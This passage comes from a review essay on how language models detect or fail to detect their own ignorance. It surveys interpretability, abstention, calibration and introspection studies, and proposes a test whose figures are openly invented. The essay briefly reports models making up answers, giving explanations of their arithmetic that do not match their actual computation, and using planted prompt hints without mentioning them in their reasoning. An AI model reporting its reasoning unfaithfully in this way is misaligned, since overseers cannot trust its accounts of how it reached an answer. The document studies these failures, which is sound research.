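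The features also affected what the model did. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline to give the birthplace of the basketball star LeBron James. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. The "unknown" feature seemed to work partly by weakening the attention that normally retrieves facts about a name.

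The researchers found the features in the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the post-trained assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a distinction that pretraining had already produced.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works as follows:

1. A "can't answer" signal is on by default whenever someone asks Claude a question.
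2. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" signal, and Claude answers.
4. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, does not activate them, so the signal stays on and Claude declines.

When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, Claude quite consistently answered that he played chess. Claude can also make up answers without this intervention if it recognises a name but has little other information about the person. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and Claude then gives a plausible answer. In one case the team traced, Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write.

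On this account, the model uses recognition of a name as a stand-in for knowledge of a particular fact about the person. That usually works, because people who appear often in text tend to have many recorded facts. It fails for a person whose name is common in the training text but whose birthday or publications are not. The evidence is incomplete, since Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. Strengthening the features for unknown names was also not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the model must contribute to the decision.

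### The commit-abstain circuit

Some questions have no answer even when their subject is familiar. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how ten post-trained models handle such questions. The models have 3 to 14 billion weights and come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with documents that lacked a necessary fact.

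The team measured each model's inclination just before it wrote its first token:

margin = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 had a margin of 3.25, so its top answering token was about 26 times as probable as its top abstaining token (e^3.25). The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (average AUROC 0.81), but the models still answered more than a quarter of those unanswerable questions.

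To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable parameter to every attention head and every feed-forward layer, the two kinds of component in a transformer. They tuned these parameters to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the parameters up in one run and down in another. The components that mattered were those whose parameters resisted the push, and they made up between 2% and 12% of each model, with a median of about 5%.

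Components that favoured answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that favoured abstaining. Roughly the first two-thirds of the models' layers contained more than twice as many components that favoured answering as components that favoured abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the inclination to answer builds up first, and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

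They tested this by strengthening each group of components up to three times:

| Components strengthened | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Those favouring answers | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Those favouring abstention | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Both changes had the expected effect, but they mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Amplifying the components favouring answers to at least ten times their normal strength almost eliminated needless abstentions. But the models kept answering many unanswerable questions even when the components favouring abstention were amplified to a thousand times their normal strength.

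Removing the components that favoured answers made the models answer more often, which fits the explanation less well. Far more decisions changed from abstaining to answering than the other way, and AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed random components. The reason is that these components also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, since the team labelled a component as favouring answers if it raised the margin more on answerable questions.

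Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' margins, and it reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Judging from the accuracy figures, it would still have answered about 24% of the unanswerable questions, so most of the improvement came from declining fewer answerable ones. A classifier given the activity of random components instead was right only 69% of the time, about the same as the margins. The circuit classifier was also more accurate than the margins on two datasets it had not trained on, by 6.9 percentage points on average.

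Semantic entropy did poorly in this comparison, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. One likely reason is that when a model declines to answer ten times in a row, the responses all mean the same thing, so the entropy is low. The measure is better suited to judging whether an answer is reliable than whether a question can be answered.

The two accounts of the internal mechanism describe different failures, which could both occur in the same model. Anthropic's account describes a failure of monitoring, in which the model abstains by default but makes up an answer when it wrongly treats a familiar name as a sign that it knows the answer. In the commit-abstain study, the model detects that the question is unanswerable but its tendency to answer is stronger, which is a failure of control. The studies used different models and different kinds of questions, and Nguyen and colleagues did not examine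 wrong answers to questions that have a right one.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Other researchers have found that a model's internal activity can contain information missing from its replies. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which probes of that activity could detect whether an answer was correct, a statement was true or a question was answerable, sometimes before the model had written anything.

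Knowing that an answer is wrong is different from knowing the right one. Suppose a model answers "Tarantino" seven times out of ten and "Fincher", the right answer, three times. If a probe of the model's activations only marks "Tarantino" as doubtful, the activations contain a warning that is missing from the model's answers. If the probe also consistently ranks "Fincher" above every other candidate, the activations can be used to identify the right answer even though the model usually gives the wrong one. A system could then improve its accuracy by generating several answers and choosing the one the probe ranks highest.

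Probes are trained on correct answers, which can make this kind of evidence look stronger than it is. A powerful enough probe might learn some of the facts itself, so it has to be accurate on questions about facts that were not in its training data. Even then, it may rely on a cue that only correlates with truth, as the probes tested on negated sentences did.

### Whether any measure shows a degree of belief

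Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* has a state of mind that helps explain what they say and how much they would bet. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually mean a credence. They think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. For example, a model's ability to navigate a place described in text might depend on degrees of confidence about the layout or on statistical patterns in language.

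Probes that predict whether statements are true do not settle the matter either, because an internal state can correlate with truth without being a belief. Even a belief-like state might record only "true" or "false", with no degrees of confidence in between.

Keeling and Street doubt that the usual measures can reveal models' credences, even if models have them. Agreement between a model's token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentage would not help much, because these are not independent evidence. The model samples its answers, including any percentage it states, from the token probabilities, which are affected by the prompt and temperature.

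Part of this objection applies to people too. Someone who is about 95% sure might say 93% one day and 97% the next, and Keeling and Street accept that an average over many reports could be informative for both people and models. Their stronger point is that nobody has explained why a model's outputs should reflect a credence at all. A model could be perfectly calibrated because it imitates a well-calibrated person. That possibility matters to developers who want a model to report honestly on its own state, but much less to someone who only needs to know which answers to trust, since the reports can be reliable without reflecting a credence.

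### Turning a score into an error guarantee

Conformal abstention makes use of a confidence score without assuming that it is a belief, or even that it is calibrated. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, show how to turn almost any uncertainty score into a rule for abstaining:

1. Collect n questions with known answers and have the model answer them all.
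2. Give each answer an uncertainty score, such as its perplexity.
3. Decide what share of future questions the model should answer, written 1 − α.
4. Put the scores in order from lowest to highest and set the threshold at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. Answer a new question only if its score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose developers have a model's scores on 999 questions and want it to answer half of all questions. They set the threshold at the 500th lowest score. The chance that a new question's score falls below this threshold is between 50% and 50.1%, whatever the score measures.

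The rule also gives a minimum for how often the answers will be right:

P(right, given that the model answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Here c is the number of right answers in the sample, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of right answers that pass the threshold. If 450 of the 600 right answers pass, 1 − β is 450/601, or about 0.75, and the minimum is 89.8%. If the model never abstained, it would be right 60% of the time.

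This improvement depends entirely on how well the score discriminates between right and wrong answers. If the score were unrelated to accuracy, only about 300 right answers would pass and the minimum would be 59.8%, so abstaining would achieve nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust the model's confidence according to how strongly its feed-forward layers, which hold much of its factual knowledge, change the direction of its internal activity. Across six datasets, the answers this method let through were right 75.0% of the time on average, more often than with the other methods they tried.

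An earlier method limited the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. A model can meet a 5% limit by answering one question in twenty and getting every one wrong. Xu and colleagues' minimum rules this out because it applies only to the questions the model answers. However, their calculation treats the share of right answers in the sample as if it were the true share. With 999 questions, chance could easily shift that share by one or two percentage points, so the 89.8% is closer to a good estimate than to a strict guarantee.

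Both results assume that the new questions are exchangeable with the sample, meaning that shuffling old and new questions together would not change the probabilities. The assumption fails if developers set the threshold with film trivia and people then ask about tax law. The minimum also applies only to the average over all the questions the model answers, so a hospital's system could meet a 90% target overall and still be wrong about most of the rare diseases it is asked to identify.

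## Telling self-knowledge from learned caution

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a little-known chemist, and it replies "I don't know". The reply is appropriate, because any date the model gave would have been wrong. There are at least three possible explanations for it:

- **The model detected its own ignorance.** Its internal activity carried a sign that it had not retrieved the date, and this led it to decline.
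- **The question looked hard.** Few people's birthdays are widely known, so anyone could guess that a model would not have this one.
- **Training taught the model to refuse.** It may decline all questions about the personal details of obscure people, including those it could answer.

Only the first explanation depends on what this particular model knows. Take two models trained on different text, only one of which has learned the chemist's birthday. If they can detect their own ignorance, one should answer and the other should decline. If they only judge how hard the question looks, they should both do the same thing. (When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models in this way, each was only slightly more confident on the questions it alone could answer.)

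A trained refusal should depend on the topic or wording of a question. It should fail on topics that the training did not cover, and raising the penalty for a mistake should have little effect on it. A model may also combine all three. Tests that score only the reply, such as EHQ-3000, cannot distinguish them.

### Letting animals and models skip a question

Psychologists had the same problem with animals, which cannot describe their own uncertainty, so they let the animals decline tests. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could take a memory test for a good reward or decline it for a smaller guaranteed one. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline.

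Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, recall that critics such as Peter Carruthers offered simpler explanations for results like these. For example, a faint memory might make the test less attractive to the monkey even if the monkey represents nothing about its own memory. To make progress, researchers eventually needed evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the opt-out test for language models. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate, and tries to get the team as many correct answers as possible. The prompt includes a record of the teammate's earlier answers, so the model can judge the teammate's ability. The model never has to state its confidence. Ackerman had already asked each model every question without a teammate, and so knew which ones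 it could answer.

A model might do well in this game by passing on whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore used statistics to remove the influence of surface cues such as a question's subject, length and human-rated difficulty. For some models, the cues also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After this correction, many models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Newer models generally did better.

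A model with a poor internal signal scores lower on that measure, even if it uses the signal well. When Ackerman instead compared the decisions with the uncertainty in the model's original answer probabilities, the best correlation was nearly 0.5.

Surface cues often predicted decisions to delegate at least as well as the model's own knowledge did, and some of these cues were misleading. Several models delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. This is what one would expect if the models had learned generally which questions are hard. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the teammate well enough for the team to beat both of its members, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

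In this game, a possible answer and the option to delegate compete to be the next token, so a model might delegate just because its best answer is improbable, without monitoring what it knows. But some models still succeeded in a version where they output only their decision to answer or delegate. Other influences may hide a model's ability. OpenAI's models, for example, nearly always leaned towards answering, even with a strong teammate.

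Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate the particular answer it would give. The model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer, and learns that the answer was wrong. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. A new prompt can change an answer by itself, so in a control condition the model learns only that its answer was lost. The score is

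lift = (change rate when "wrong" − change rate when "lost") / (1 − change rate when "lost")

If a model changed 52% of its answers in the first condition and 20% in the second, its lift would be 0.32/0.80, or 0.40. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could also change more answers by guessing, choosing something implausible or adding randomness. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of questions that fit none of these strategies. According to Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it picked its original second choice 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three other options.

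The two games seem to test separate abilities, since different models did well at each. Ackerman compares this to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people know that they know a word but cannot produce it.

### Whether confidence causes a model to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, and it answered 64% correctly. When they added an option to abstain, it abstained on 57%. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording, or how easily relevant information could be found.

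However, the difficulty score was GPT-4o's own average accuracy over 20 runs, so the study did not test whether an outsider could have predicted the abstentions just as well. The abstentions were also not very selective. GPT-4o withheld more than half its answers, but the accuracy of the rest rose only from 64% to 69%. This may be partly because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

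The researchers then changed the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open Google model. They compared its activity when an answer beat the option to abstain by a wide margin with its activity when the margin was narrow, and used the difference as a "confidence" direction. Pushing the activity one way along this direction made Gemma abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 7.0%.

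This is good evidence that an internal state controls abstention. It is less clear that the state represents the chance of being right, because the researchers defined the direction partly by how attractive abstaining was. The direction could partly represent willingness to answer.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. A person usually knows whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while other people have to rely on clues. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. To test for this, researchers compare the model's predictions about itself with an outside observer's predictions about it.

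A report can sound introspective and still fail this comparison. In one experiment, models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, they generally answered "high", whatever the real setting. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared these reports with judgements by other models given only the prompt and the sentence. The models that wrote the sentences were no more accurate.

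In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported an early success. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the third letter, without first writing the answer. This training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained GPT-4o on a record of Llama 70B's behaviour, but Llama still predicted that behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. The method failed on more complex tasks.

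A LessWrong reader discussing *llms can learn about themselves by introspection* suggested that the models had only learned to rephrase the question. A model would turn "What would the third letter of your answer be?" into "What is the third letter of the answer?" and work that out in the usual way. It would have an advantage over an outsider because the same network produces both the prediction and the answer, but it would not need to represent anything about its own thinking. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that a model may predict its own outputs better than another model's simply because the two learned from different data or in different ways.

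Later studies have disagreed, partly because they test different kinds of prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. It also trained each model on the other's record, and each predicted these effects for the other model as well as that model did for itself.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. The correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.19. When Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an outside analyst and made the predictions from the same records, the correlation was 0.28.

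By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers gave others more help in predicting its behaviour than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer. This held for every model family tested, including Gemma 3, which does not write out its reasoning first.

### What models know about their own right answers

The key test of a model's ability to recognise its own ignorance is whether it can predict its own correctness better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage. Qwen2.5 was better than Llama 3 at judging whether Llama 3's answers were correct, and the two were about equally good when they saw only the questions.

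In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that tests like this can hide privileged information because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The three models they tested agreed in this sense on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An outside model can therefore do well on such tests by using its own chance of success as an estimate of the other model's.

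To measure this, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own activity while it processed the question, and others read another model's activity. On the full sets of questions, probes on the model's own activity had no consistent advantage. On questions that only one of the two models got right, they had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics.

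That difference makes sense because whether a model remembers an obscure fact depends on its particular training, while a long calculation tends to be hard for every model. The result is good evidence that models contain some privileged information about their own factual knowledge. It does not show that this information affects whether they answer, because trained probes made the predictions.

Singh and colleagues applied a similar check to experiments in which models seemed to report their own internal states. The models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so good predictions did not require access to the internal states.

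### Planting a concept and asking about it

Instead of looking for a natural state that outsiders cannot infer, researchers can create one. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, in experiments first published in 2025:

1. Record the model's activity when someone asks it about a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The result is a direction that stands for bread.
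2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its mind, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the "bread" direction to its activity in some trials and nothing in others.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injection before it mentions bread, and then identifies the concept correctly.

The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable.

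In one failure, Claude said that it detected nothing after an injection of "ocean", then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Claude was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in open models and traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 3. Some features respond to the injection and suppress others that favour the default answer, "no". A familiar name suppresses Claude's default refusal to answer in a similar way. The base version of Gemma 3 reported an injection in about 42% of trials whether or not there had been one, so the ability to tell the difference came from post-training.

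Post-training can also hide the ability. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate in Gemma 3 from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a more informative prompt raised Qwen's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%. A model can therefore detect more than its ordinary answers show.

It is still unclear what the models are detecting. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald report in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models often notice an injection but cannot identify the concept, and then guess common words such as "apple".

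Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its internal activity. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 often reported these prompts as injections. They could not reliably tell the prompts from actual changes to their internal activity, even when "manipulated by the text" was one of the options. The models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

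A model may also need little self-knowledge to say where an injection happened. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) describes changing a model's activity during one of nine sentences and asking it which one. The base version of OLMo 3, an open model, answered correctly 90% of the time. But a simple probe reached 98% very early in pretraining, when the model's own answers were still at chance. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, where chance is 11%. So the injection leaves an obvious trace that a model could report without any broader access to its own workings.

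All these experiments concern concepts that researchers planted. Noticing a planted concept does not show that a model can notice an ordinary event, such as its own failure to retrieve a birthday.

### Invented explanations in models and people

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The explanation did not match the parallel pathways that had produced the answer. Claude's training text contains many explanations of the school method, so Claude can repeat one without access to its own computation.

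People also invent explanations. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a close parallel in language models. When the correct option came first in every example in the prompt, the models followed that pattern in their answers. In other experiments, models used hints planted in the prompt but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

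A person can be wrong about how they reached an answer and still know whether it is right. Most people, for example, can recognise a friend's face with justified confidence without knowing how they do it. The addition result is therefore strong evidence against trusting models' explanations of their own methods, but only weak evidence about whether they can recognise their own ignorance.

People can also misjudge what they know. Singh and colleagues cite Asher Koriat's research suggesting that people may judge how well they have memorised something from shallow cues such as familiarity, rather than from the memory itself. A model does something similar if it treats a familiar name as a sign that it knows a fact. Şenol and colleagues cite Justin Kruger and David Dunning's finding that people who are bad at a task may fail to notice how badly they are doing.

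### Whether people would meet the standard

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model must have privileged access, and its report must come from an internal state that represents another of its states. Accurate reports alone don't show that a model meets the second condition. Their example is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measurement exceeds a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

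It is debatable whether people meet this standard. Carruthers argues that people learn about their own minds largely by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. Singh and colleagues accept that this kind of self-knowledge is easier to attain, but they criticize the stronger claim that models can inspect their hidden states directly.

A model can track what it knows and act on that without meeting the stronger standard, since a simple internal mechanism could be enough. To distinguish such tracking from general caution, researchers need to find out whether the model's decisions depend on its own internal state and contain information that a well-informed outsider lacks.

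People would probably pass such a test for many everyday facts. A stranger who knows how famous an actor is still cannot tell whether a particular person remembers the actor's name. But there is no human score for Ackerman's games, and Ackerman recommends running comparable studies with people. A correlation of 0.3 is far from perfect, but we cannot call it worse than human until someone runs those studies.

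### A combined test

Each existing experiment leaves out something that another one includes. The test below combines them. All its numbers are invented.

1. **Matched questions.** Researchers write 1,000 questions about real people and give each one an invented twin with the same topic, wording and style of name. They first make the model answer every question several times with no option to pass, and find that it knows the answers to 500 of the real ones. They also test a second model trained on different text.
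2. **Varied stakes.** The model now meets each question four times, and may answer or pass. A right answer earns one point, a pass earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs 1, 3, 9 or 19 points. The number of penalties at which the model still answers, from zero to four, serves as its confidence. Nobody has to ask it for a percentage.
3. **An outside predictor.** The second model sees the same questions and a large record of the first model's successes and failures on other questions. It then predicts which ones the first model will get right.
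4. **An internal intervention.** On some questions that the model can answer, researchers block the activity that retrieves the fact. The wording stays the same, so nothing changes for the outsider. In a control condition, they disturb the model's activity equally strongly in a way that does not affect its accuracy.
5. **Unfamiliar topics.** One group of questions comes from subjects that appeared in neither the model's training on when to refuse nor the outsider's record.

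Suppose the model's confidence has a discrimination (AUROC) of 0.80 on the real questions, and the outsider's predictions score 0.78. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge. With 1,000 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.02, and because the outsider did almost as well, most of the model's score could come from judging how hard the questions look. If the outsider had scored 0.60, the model would clearly have used something the outsider lacked.

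The two models may still differ on the questions that only one of them can answer. Suppose there are 200 such questions, and the model scores 0.70 on them while the outsider scores 0.55. That gap would be hard to explain by chance or general difficulty. The table shows what each explanation might predict for the whole test.

| Invented result | Detects its own ignorance | Judges how hard questions look | Refuses certain topics |
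|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, all real questions (outsider: 0.78) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination, questions only one model can answer (outsider: 0.55) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Passes on real questions it can answer, penalty of 3 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Passes on the invented twins of those questions | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| Passes on the same real questions with retrieval blocked | 70% | 30% | 40% |
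| Real questions answered, penalty of 1 and then 9 | 65%, 35% | 65%, 35% | 55%, 55% |
| Discrimination, unfamiliar topics (outsider: 0.74) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Raising the penalty reveals whether a model's refusals are fixed, but it does not separate the other two explanations, because a model can also respond to a higher penalty by avoiding questions that look hard. The tests with invented twins and blocked retrieval can tell these explanations apart, since in both the model lacks the answer to a question that looks just like one it can answer.

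The control disturbance addresses Singh and colleagues' objection. If it also raised passes from 30% to 70%, the model would be reacting to anything unusual in its activity. If passes stayed near 30%, the model would be responding more specifically to the missing fact. Researchers should also repeat the test with only "answer" or "pass" as possible outputs, as Ackerman did, so that the model cannot pass simply because "pass" is more probable than a weak answer.

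Real models would probably give mixed results. A model might beat the outsider on the 200 questions but not react when researchers block retrieval. It may then be relying on lasting facts it has learned about itself, such as that it is bad at recalling chemists' birthdays, rather than checking whether it has retrieved a particular date.

Conversely, blocking retrieval might make the model pass more often even though it never beats the outsider on ordinary questions. Its decisions would then depend on an internal signal, but that signal would usually add nothing to what the outsider can infer from the question. Such a model could still be useful, because it might detect a failure that can't be predicted from the question.

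People could take every part of this test except the internal intervention. The outsider would be a second person with a record of the first person's results. If people beat their outsiders by a wide margin on the questions that only one of the two could answer, and models did not beat theirs by such a margin, that would be a real difference between human and machine self-knowledge.
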